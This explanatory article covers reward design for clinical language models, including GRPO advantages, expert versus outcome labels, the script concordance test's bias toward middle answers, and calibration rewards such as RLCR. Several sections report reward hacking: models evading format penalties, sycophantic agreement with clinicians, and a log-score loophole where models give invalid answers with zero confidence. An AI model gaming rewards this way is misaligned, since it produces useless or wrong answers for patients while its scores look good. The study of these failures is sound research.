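# Reward design for clinical language models: penalising extreme or inconsistent predictions and rewarding agreement with experts

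## How a reward shapes a clinical language model

A clinical language model is a large language model adapted to medical work, such as answering examination questions, suggesting diagnoses or estimating a patient's risk of dying. It gets most of its medical knowledge from pretraining, in which developers train a general model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Developers can then change how it answers by having it imitate good examples, or by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This score, called the reward, can be as simple as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but developers of clinical models increasingly add terms for sensible probabilities, consistency and agreement with doctors.

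### Learning from examples

Training a model to imitate example answers is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect questions with good answers and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each token of the example answer more probable. *Toward large reasoning models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains that the objective is still next-token prediction, except that the training error is generally calculated only on the answer.

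The weakness of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is that its error measures resemblance to a text. If the right drug is heparin, the error depends on how much probability the model gave to "heparin". It is the same whether the rest went to "warfarin", a different drug, or to a vague "consider an anticoagulant". *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (Tanna and Jindal, 2026) uses this example to argue for rewards. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a fine-tuned model may reproduce the phrasing of clinical reasoning without the causal relationships behind it. Still, SFT is a strong baseline. The best exact-match score in Tanna and Jindal's experiments, 0.775, came from plain SFT on a 7-billion-parameter model, and their reinforcement learning runs on that model collapsed.

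Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of single examples. In the standard version, people rank answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to raise the predicted score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the second model and directly trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The results depend heavily on how the pairs are chosen. When Tanna and Jindal picked rejected answers at random from the wrong options of a medical exam, DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one small model (0.600 against 0.680) and better on another (0.640 against 0.570).

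### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers to a question, the reward scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then samples again. Training never shows the model a correct answer, so even a good answer earns no reward if the model never samples it.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, is now a common method for medical models too. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the first, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average as the yardstick. The advantage of answer *i* is

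$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and *G* the size of the group. Take an invented patient with sudden, tearing chest pain whose correct diagnosis is aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the main artery. The model samples eight answers, and the reward is 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for anything else. The group mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484.

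| Diagnosis given | Answers | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic dissection | 3 | 1 | +0.625 | +1.29 |
| Heart attack | 4 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 1 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |

The update makes the three answers with a positive advantage more probable and the other five less probable. The exact advantages depend on the group size and on how one computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.21 and −0.72. To keep the step small, the method clips large changes in probability and adds a penalty for moving far from an earlier version of the model. In the basic form, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so when bad reasoning happens to end in "aortic dissection", the update reinforces the reasoning along with the diagnosis. If all eight answers are right, or all eight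 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

That last property changes once the reward has more than one term.

### A reward with several terms

The composite reward in what follows is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 R_{\text{correct}} + w_2 R_{\text{calibration}} + w_3 R_{\text{consistency}} + w_4 R_{\text{expert}}$$

The first term scores the answer against the truth, or the best available substitute for it. The second may score the model's stated probabilities against what happened, or it may be an extremity penalty, which lowers the reward for probabilities near 0 or 1 whether or not the predictions are right. The third rewards outputs that are consistent with one another, for instance across different wordings of the same case. The fourth rewards agreement with a clinician's decision, reasoning, choice of evidence or rating.

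The weights determine how much each term counts relative to the others. With $w_1 = 1$ for correctness and $w_4 = 0.3$ for agreement with experts, a correct diagnosis that the experts rejected scores 1, and a wrong one that they endorsed scores 0.3. In principle, then, a term with a small weight only decides between answers that otherwise score equally.

In GRPO, a secondary reward term can have a large effect even when its weight is small. Suppose the model gets a hard case wrong in all eight samples, but two of them match the diagnosis of an expert panel that was also wrong. With an agreement weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1 twice and 0 six times. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the two matching answers each get an advantage of +1.73, more than a correct answer earned in the table above. A weight of 0.01 or 0.5 would give the same advantage, because dividing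 by the standard deviation cancels the weight. When the samples for a question do not differ in correctness, the secondary terms alone determine the advantages, however small their weights.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) analysed this loss of information in general and proposed normalising each term separately before applying the weights. In one experiment on how weights work in practice, they trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was easier to satisfy, and a small model nearly maximised it within about 100 training steps, while its correctness dipped. On a larger model, halving the weight on length made almost no difference to how often answers exceeded the limit, and only cutting it to a quarter had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct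 worked better. With that change and separate normalisation, accuracy on a hard mathematics test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

None of this work was clinical. But the same thing could well happen with a clinical reward if sounding moderate, or guessing what doctors would say, is easier for a model than getting a hard diagnosis right. Modest weights on moderation and agreement would then do little to prevent it.

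Tanna and Jindal's composite clinical reward gives a weight of 0.6 to the rating of a language model acting as judge, 0.3 to the overlap of medical concepts with a reference answer, and 0.1 to "consistency". A 3.8-billion-parameter model trained with this reward reached an exact-match score of 0.700, compared with 0.667 with the judge but no concept overlap and 0.592 with the overlap but no judge. On 500 test questions, neither the gain over 0.667 nor the gain over supervised fine-tuning (0.680) was statistically significant. Word overlap with the reference answer, a less strict measure, improved clearly, from 0.145 to 0.202.

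The names of reward terms can be misleading, so they need checking against the formulas. Tanna and Jindal's consistency term only penalises repeated phrases, whereas the consistency reward in the *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) scores whether a medical model's reasoning agrees with its final summary. Tanna and Jindal intend their judge term to favour high ratings, but the published formula measures only how concentrated the judge's ratings are. An answer therefore gets the same reward whether the judge is certain it deserves 0 out of 5 or certain it deserves 5.

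The word "expert" is also used loosely. The reward in *MedResearcher-R1* (2025) combines task accuracy, a penalty for redundant tool use and an "expert" term scored by another language model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses several clinical models trained on scores from language-model judges. None of those studies prospectively compared training labels made by the judge with labels made by clinicians, using clinical measures independent of the judge. It is therefore mostly unknown whether a model trained this way agrees with doctors or with another model's approximation of their judgement.

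### Ranking patients and stating their risk

Understanding the second term requires the distinction medical statisticians draw between discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk, with those who have the disease above those who do not. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it assigns a 20% risk will have the disease.

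In a hypothetical example, two groups of 50 patients have chest pain. Five patients in the first group are having a heart attack, and 20 in the second. Model A assigns a risk of 10% to everyone in the first group and 40% to everyone in the second. Model B assigns 2% and 95%. The two models rank the patients identically, so their discrimination is equal, but only A is calibrated. Model C assigns 25% to all 100 patients. Since 25 of them are having a heart attack, C is also calibrated, but it is useless for deciding whom to treat first. A proper scoring rule, meaning a score that a forecaster maximises on average by reporting its actual probability estimates, would score A higher than B or C.

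Differences in calibration can change who gets treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, compared on two million patients. Their discrimination was almost the same (0.771 and 0.776 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). At the usual treatment threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other overestimated risk and selected 206. Discrimination measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it cannot detect such an error. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every risk from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave its discrimination score unchanged, even though no woman would then qualify for advanced surgery.

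The calibration slope measures whether a model's predictions are too extreme or too moderate. It should be 1, and it is lower when predictions are too extreme and higher when they are too moderate. One model of coronary artery disease, developed at 18 European and American centres, had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on patients in Innsbruck. Moving its predictions toward the middle would have helped. An extremity penalty pushes predictions toward the middle whatever the slope, so it harms models whose slope is already above 1.

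### What counts as the right answer

Every reward term that compares an answer with a target needs a label. In medicine, this is either an expert label, which records what a clinician or panel judged, or an outcome label, which records what happened to the patient or what a definitive test showed.

In an invented case, a woman of sixty arrives at an emergency department with nausea and an aching jaw. The physician thinks a heart attack unlikely and sends her home without a test, but four days later she returns with a heart attack. The expert label for the first visit is "low risk, no test needed", and the outcome label is "heart attack". A model that had put her risk at 30% and recommended a test would lose reward under the expert label and gain it under the outcome label.

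One such patient proves little, since a physician who correctly puts a risk at 3% will still see the event in about three of every hundred patients. The pattern has to appear across many patients, and *Diagnosing Physician Error* found that it does. The paper used a statistical model of heart attack risk to find patients whose physicians' testing decisions conflicted with the model's prediction, then used the patients' later health to judge which had been right. Physicians tested predictably low-risk patients, who did not benefit. They also left predictably high-risk patients untested, and those patients later suffered adverse events, including death. A language model rewarded for matching these decisions would learn to make both errors.

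Outcome labels are also flawed, because treatment affects which outcomes can be observed. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient who is comatose after a cardiac arrest, nobody finds out whether that patient would have woken. For some of the most serious decisions in medicine, an expert label is therefore the only kind available. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about what would have happened as labels for such patients, and acknowledges that the guesses may be wrong and that experts disagree about the same patient. Testing only on the clear cases does not solve the problem, since it can hide poor predictions on the uncertain ones.

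### Reward hacking and the case for caution

Any reward is a proxy for what its designers want, and a model can raise it without improving what it was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) identifies reward hacking by a score from the automatic checker that rises while actual correctness falls.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) studied a simple clinical example in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*. Developers had told models to reason in one marked block and answer in another, but some models put the bare answer in the reasoning block or reasoned outside it. Bin Tarek and Beheshti gave 1.0 for a correct answer and subtracted weighted penalties for these two violations. On 200 exam questions, the violation rate fell from 23% to 5% for one small model and from 11% to 6% for another. But on health questions from a different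 benchmark, the second model's violation rate rose from 32% to 36% and its accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. The reductions may also overstate the improvement, because the test counted violations with the same kinds of rule that the penalties used in training.

Formatting tricks are easier to recognise as failures than behaviour that satisfies a reward term exactly as written. A model can avoid an extremity penalty by never stating 3% or 97%. It can earn an agreement reward by predicting the answer most clinicians would give, whether or not that answer is correct, and a habit of agreeing may carry over into sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's view because the user holds it. Avoiding extremes and giving the conventional answer are often good medicine, because an overconfident model does better with fewer extreme predictions and the conventional answer is usually right. They lead to errors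 only for patients for whom the extreme prediction or the unpopular diagnosis was correct, and an average score can easily hide these errors.

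## The script concordance test: overconfident models and a score that favours the middle

One argument for penalising extreme answers comes from the script concordance test (SCT), which medical schools use to see how students revise a judgement when new information arrives. Language models that took the test scored below experienced doctors and chose the ends of the answer scale too often. But critics in medical education showed in 2013 that the usual scoring method favours answers near the middle, whether or not they are right. This makes the models' scores harder to interpret and would make the SCT score a poor reward.

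### How the test works

Script theory holds that clinicians organise their knowledge in "scripts", networks that link a disease to its signs and to the options for managing it. The script concordance test checks whether an examinee's scripts lead to the same judgements as those of experienced doctors. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes the format. A few sentences introduce a patient whose case is uncertain even for experts. Each question then names a hypothesis, adds one new finding and asks how the finding affects the hypothesis.

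Suppose a man arrives at hospital short of breath, and the hypothesis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The new finding is that he had a knee replaced two weeks ago. The examinee picks one of five answers, from −2 (the hypothesis becomes very unlikely) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (very likely). Other questions use the same scale to rate how useful a test or treatment would be.

An answer of 0 means that the finding has no bearing on the hypothesis. Fournier and colleagues write that 0 is "not a shelter for candidates without a clear opinion", and that it takes experience to say that a finding is irrelevant.

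The answer key is a vote. A panel of 10 to 20 experienced physicians takes the test, each of them alone, and the credit for an answer depends on how many of them gave it:

$$\text{credit} = \frac{\text{panellists who chose this answer}}{\text{panellists who chose the commonest answer}}$$

If 15 panellists choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0, those answers earn 1, 0.13 and 0.07, and the other two answers earn nothing. The final score is the average credit, as a percentage. It reflects agreement with pooled expert opinion and not with an external standard, as *Pain Management in Older Adults* says of its own test. The answer key therefore consists of expert labels and does not record outcomes.

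A script concordance test includes some questions that divide the expert panel by design. These would be bad questions in a multiple-choice exam, but here they are better at separating experienced examinees from inexperienced ones than questions the panel agrees on, so Fournier and colleagues advise a balance between the two kinds.

### Ten models take the test

In 2025 Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues published a benchmark of 750 SCT questions in the journal NEJM AI. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the questions came from 10 datasets in several countries and specialties, nine of which had not been public before. The team tested 10 models and compared them with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists).

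OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, o1-preview at 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 at 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview at 52.1%. Such models score much higher on multiple-choice medical exams. The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but scored lower than senior residents and attending physicians.

McCoy and colleagues also found "striking overconfidence" in the models' answers, with too many large shifts of belief and too few answers of 0. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that about 30% of the questions contained a red herring, a finding that should not change the diagnosis, and that the models treated it as significant around 90% of the time.

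McCoy told the newspaper that the more powerful reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, were especially bad at this. University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) likewise blames some recent improvements in reasoning for worsening the overconfidence. The scores only partly support this account. The reasoning model o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o in both the final study and *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version with four models. But o3, which scored highest, is a reasoning model too. The models also differ in many ways besides their reasoning training, so a ranking cannot isolate its effect.

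These findings lead easily to the idea of training models against extreme answers. In *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*, Pittman discusses the findings alongside the idea of rewarding appropriate uncertainty and penalising overconfidence, but credits that idea to OpenAI researchers writing about why models invent facts, not to McCoy's team.

### Why the middle pays

In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) reanalysed the results of an earlier SCT. They found that examinees could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the examinees who used the scale as intended.

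A small invented test shows how this can happen. Ten panellists answer two questions. Their votes lean towards the hypothesis on question A and equally far against it on question B.

| Answer | Votes on A | Credit on A | Votes on B | Credit on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| +1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An examinee who answers 0 on both cases scores 80% without reading either. Another correctly judges that the finding supports the hypothesis in case A and counts against it in case B, but overstates both by answering +2 and −2, and scores 0%. Someone who gets both directions wrong, with −1 on A and +1 on B, still scores 20%. The panellists would average 84% against their own key, only slightly more than the examinee who always answers 0.

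Lineberry and colleagues attribute the advantage of middle answers to the criteria for choosing questions, combined with a statistical artefact of the format. Test writers prefer questions that divide the panel. Fournier and colleagues observe that questions on which most panellists answer −2 or +2 tend to have clear answers, so test writers choose fewer of them. On the remaining questions, the votes spread over neighbouring answers. Because 0 is between the two sides, it earns partial credit on questions that lean either way, whereas +2 earns credit only on those that lean strongly upwards.

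The middle answer does not score best on every question. If five panellists answer −1 and five answer +1, then −1 and +1 both earn full credit, although they contradict each other, and 0 earns nothing. Lineberry and colleagues also argue that the scoring builds logical inconsistencies of this sort into the key, and they conclude that "aggregate scoring of SCTs cannot be recommended".

### The case for the test

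Supporters of the test point out that scores rise with experience. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) gave one to 155 people. Medical students averaged 51.6%, residents 71.2% and radiation oncologists 76.7%. *Assessing decision-making skills with the Script Concordance Test (SCT)*, on a test in neurology and emergency medicine, also found that experts scored significantly higher than students. A preference for moderate answers alone would probably not produce this rise unless the preference also grew with experience. It may well grow somewhat, since doctors who have seen many misleading findings could be slower to choose +2. The rise is good evidence that the score partly reflects clinical knowledge, but it does not show how much of the score is due to answering style.

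Supporters also cite reliability. Both studies report a high coefficient alpha (0.90 and 0.85), a statistic that rises when examinees who do well on some questions also do well on the others. Lineberry and colleagues reply that alpha leaves out error from the choice of panel. In the invented test, if one panellist changes a vote on question A from +1 to 0, then 0 becomes the answer that earns full credit and +1 earns 0.8. Fournier and colleagues recommend at least 15 panellists for important exams, which makes such changes less likely, though they can still happen when the vote is close. Someone who always answers 0 would also look perfectly stable across panels, as long as the panels kept voting near the middle.

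Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, examined the criticism that examinees can game the test. Using three published datasets, they calculated that random guessing would score about two standard deviations below the average examinee. This is reassuring about guessing but not about always answering 0, because random guesses land on one of the two ends of the scale twice as often as on 0. In the invented test, random guessing would earn 40% on average, half of what answering 0 every time earns.

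Test writers can remove some of the weaknesses. The neurology and emergency medicine test excluded questions on which the experts' answers did not cluster around the most common one, which removes keys that reward contradictory answers. That rule would not have removed questions A and B, where the votes do cluster. Fournier and colleagues' advice to spread the correct answers evenly over the scale would reduce what an examinee gains by always answering 0, as long as test writers keep enough questions whose best answer is −2 or +2.

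Lineberry and colleagues recommend a three-point scale instead of a five-point one, according to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist exams in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. On a three-point scale, examinees who choose the right direction can't lose credit for overstating it. On questions A and B, though, the middle answer would still earn 0.8. Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016) note in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* that the choice of scoring method depends on what one thinks the test measures. Supporters and critics have not agreed on what it measures.

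### Reading the models' scores

A score of 100% requires choosing the panel's most common answer every time, which few doctors manage, so o3's 67.8% does not mean that it got about two thirds of the questions right. The radiation oncologists in Lambert and colleagues' study scored 76.7%. Part of the drop from multiple-choice exams therefore comes from the scale itself. Comparing models with doctors is fairer, because both are scored the same way, but it is still biased. Lineberry and colleagues warned that the scoring works against examinees who readily choose extreme answers, and McCoy and colleagues found that the models do this. Some of the gap between models and attending physicians could come from answers that are too strong rather than answers in the wrong direction.

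The wording of the scale may add to the problem. Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, describes +2 as meaning the hypothesis is now almost certain, while other versions label it "much more likely". A finding that multiplies the odds of a rare disease by ten can raise its probability from 1% to about 9%, which makes the disease much more likely but still far from certain. A model that treats +2 as "strong evidence" will choose it more often than a panel that treats it as "nearly proved", even if their assessments of the patient match.

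A useful check would be to score an imaginary model that answers 0 to all 750 questions. If 0 was the panel's most common answer to every red herring, the model would get 30% from those questions alone. To match Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, it would then need an average credit of 0.32 on the remaining questions, and to match GPT-4o it would need 0.48. Neither figure is implausible for a test of this kind. If a model could equal GPT-4o without any medical knowledge, the ranking would be weak evidence about clinical reasoning.

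The red herring questions are stronger evidence of a real fault than the overall scores. A model that gives weight to an irrelevant finding has made a mistake about the patient, whether it answers +1 or +2. Missing nine in ten of these questions means losing full credit on 27% of the test, which could account for much of the gap between the models and the doctors. To correct this fault, models need to recognise irrelevant findings, because a general lean towards the middle of the scale would only hide it.

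### A second benchmark with a different score

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, including McCoy, 2025) is a benchmark built from the notes of real emergency-room patients. It uses SCT-style questions, but each has one consensus answer instead of a panel vote. At each step of its 194 cases, the model receives a new laboratory result or scan, rates its effect on a diagnosis from −2 to +2, and ranks the competing diagnoses again. Two emergency physicians rated each step independently, and a third resolved their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time.

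The score is a weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between model and physicians with the disagreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{|i-j|}{4}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of times the physicians answered *i* and the model *j*, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if their answers were unrelated. The weight $w_{ij}$ grows with the distance between the two answers, so answering +2 when the physicians answered +1 is penalised a quarter as much as answering +2 when they answered −2. A model that always answers 0 gets a kappa of zero, because its answers carry no information about the physicians' answers. Kappa therefore corrects both defects in the invented test.

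On this measure, seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.69, and the small model Phi-4 scored 0.54. When the models also received a physician's explanation of the finding, all of them improved, most to between 0.75 and 0.81. Mehandru and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have trouble using evidence and do not merely lack knowledge, but they caution that the explanations may have helped by pointing to the relevant diagnosis. In the final ranking of diagnoses, the two physicians agreed with each other more closely (rank correlation 0.77) than the best model agreed with the consensus (0.63).

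The benchmark includes two models both with and without extended reasoning, so it also allows a cleaner test of whether reasoning makes models overreact. It counts non-zero updates, which are the times a model changed its assessment of a diagnosis, and measures coherence as the share of those updates that matched the change in the model's own ranking.

| Model | Kappa | Non-zero updates | Coherence |
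|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 354 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 323 | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 418 | 97.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking | 0.652 | 737 | 87.4% |

With extended reasoning, the Claude model changed its assessment far more often and ranked the diagnoses significantly worse, which fits McCoy's account. GPT-5.2 changed its assessment slightly less often, with no significant difference in either measure of agreement over time. So overreacting to evidence looks like a feature of particular models rather than a general effect of reasoning. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the newer ones may behave differently.

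### The score as a reward

Mehandru and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from physician feedback as one untested way to close the gap. An SCT seems a convenient source of this feedback because it already turns expert judgement into a score between 0 and 1, but that score favours answers in the middle of the scale when a model is unsure.

Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a finding supports the hypothesis, as in question A, and 30% to the opposite, as in question B. Answering +1 has an expected score of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, while answering 0 scores 0.8 in either case. The model must be more than 75% confident of the direction for +1 to have the higher expected score. Below that, it scores better by answering that the finding is irrelevant, even though it gives that possibility no probability. Training on this score would make 0 a safe answer for an uncertain model,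 which Fournier and colleagues said it was not.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) can strengthen this pull. If a model answers question A eight times, the five answers of +2 might each earn a reward of 0 and the three answers of 0 a reward of 0.8. Each answer of 0 then gets an advantage of +1.29, the same as each correct diagnosis of aortic dissection in the earlier example, although its reward is only 0.8. The +2 answers were too emphatic, but they were on the side that five of the ten panellists favoured and only one opposed. The update moves the model towards answering 0, which means that the finding doesn't matter.

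Such training would probably raise the SCT score of a model with the faults that McCoy and colleagues describe, and some of the improvement would be real, since 0 is the right answer to a red herring. But the score alone could not distinguish a model that had learned to spot irrelevant findings from one that had learned to avoid extreme answers. It would help to use the method from *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020), in which medical students explained each answer in writing and the researchers counted how many of the credited answers came from correct reasoning. A simpler check for a language model is to include plenty of questions whose right answer is clearly −2 or +2 and report the results on them separately. A model that had merely shifted its answers towards the middle would do worse on those questions.

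Training also needs far more questions than an exam does, and panels of 15 doctors are expensive. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* tried replacing the panel with six language models, which produced the scoring key for a 32-question test written by ChatGPT-4o. Using such a key as a reward would train a model to agree with other models' predictions of what doctors would say. If those models also overrate irrelevant findings, the key would reward that error too.

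Distance from a consensus answer is a better basis for a reward. Kappa is calculated over a whole set of answers, so it cannot score a single one, but a developer could use its weights and give each answer 1 minus a quarter of its distance from the consensus. If the consensus is +1 on question A and −1 on question B, the expected score for the model that is 70% sure is 0.85 for answering +1 and 0.75 for answering 0. Stating a direction now scores better than answering 0 whenever the model is more than 50% sure, and overstating the right direction by one step earns 0.75 instead of nothing.

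## Rewarding honest probabilities

An answer on the script concordance scale uses one number to express both how strong the evidence is and how sure the examinee is about it. A model can separate the two by giving its best answer and then stating the probability that this answer is right. If the reward scores that probability with a proper scoring rule, the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence.

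### Why rewarding correctness alone teaches confident guessing

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know", so guessing earns more on average whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, blame this kind of scoring for some of the plausible falsehoods that language models state confidently.

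The reward also ignores how confident the model is. A wrong diagnosis scores 0 whether the model claims to be 30% or 99% sure, so, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, nothing in the training lowers the model's confidence when it is wrong. Training can even raise confidence, because average correctness is highest when a model puts all its probability on a single correct response, as Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and a correctness reward. Its average confidence on a hard competition exam rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model became more accurate but also more overconfident.

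### Two scores that favour honesty

Let *q* be the confidence a model states, and let *c* be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared gap between them, $(q-c)^2$. The log score is $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, and higher is better. A model that is 90% confident gets a Brier penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Its log score is −0.11 if it is right and −2.30 if it is wrong. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, but the log score has no lower limit. A wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence has a log score of −6.9.

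To see that the Brier score favours honesty, suppose the model believes its answer has a probability *p* of being right. Its expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p$$
$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the squared term is zero only when $q = p$. The expected log score is also best only at $q = p$, because its slope, $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only there.

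The proof holds for every *p*, including values close to 0 and 1. Developers can apply the same score to a predicted risk, with *c* recording whether the event happened. If a patient's risk of a heart attack is 3%, a model that states 3% has an expected penalty of 0.029. If it states 20% out of caution, the expected penalty doubles to 0.058. Stating 3% when the risk is really 20% adds the same amount to the expected penalty. A proper scoring rule therefore discourages extreme predictions only when the evidence doesn't support them, whereas an extremity penalty also discourages justified ones.

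### Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards

A reward made up only of the Brier score has an obvious loophole: a model can give an absurd answer with zero confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it by subtracting the Brier penalty from a reward for correctness. Their method is Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), and its reward is

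$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Reporting the probability honestly earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. In general, an honest model earns an average of $p^2$, where *p* is the chance that its answer is right. Because $p^2$ rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.49.

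This reward can also be understood in terms of decision thresholds, which is closer to how doctors use a risk estimate. If a quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −3 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only for someone more than 75% sure. Changing the penalty changes the threshold, much as doctors require different levels of certainty for different treatments. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that averaging the scores from such quizzes over all thresholds gives a reward that favours honest confidence, and the RLCR reward belongs to this family.

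A model learns much less from a reward with a single confidence threshold. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. It learned whether its chance of being right was above one half, but its stated confidence remained poorly calibrated.

### When a wrong answer pays

The Brier penalty in RLCR cannot simply be replaced with any other proper scoring rule. Take correctness plus the log score, and an answer with a 50% chance of being right. An honest model states 0.5 and earns on average

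$$0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$$

A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns $0 + \ln 1 = 0$. According to Tan and colleagues, this is more than the expected reward for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right, which would include many hard diagnoses.

Damani and colleagues give the general condition that, at any confidence *p*, the penalty for being right can exceed the penalty for being wrong by at most the reward for correctness. With the Brier score, the difference is $1-2p$, which is at most 1. With the log score, it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no finite reward for correctness is large enough.

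Even a bounded penalty can fail if it is weighted too heavily. If the Brier penalty counts twice as much as correctness, an honest answer earns $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A composite clinical reward should therefore weight the Brier term no more than correctness.

A model exploited this loophole in a toy task by Damani and colleagues, where it was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. With the log score, it soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, and its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier score, its accuracy was 34.4%. The log score did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two different passages. Accuracy there was 59.5% with the log score and 62.1% with the Brier score.

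Tan and colleagues later found the problem on realistic questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a harder version of HotpotQA that leaves out some passages, and measured accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
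| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. The models sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A clinical model with the same fault would stop giving useful answers for difficult patients first, while its calibration looked excellent.

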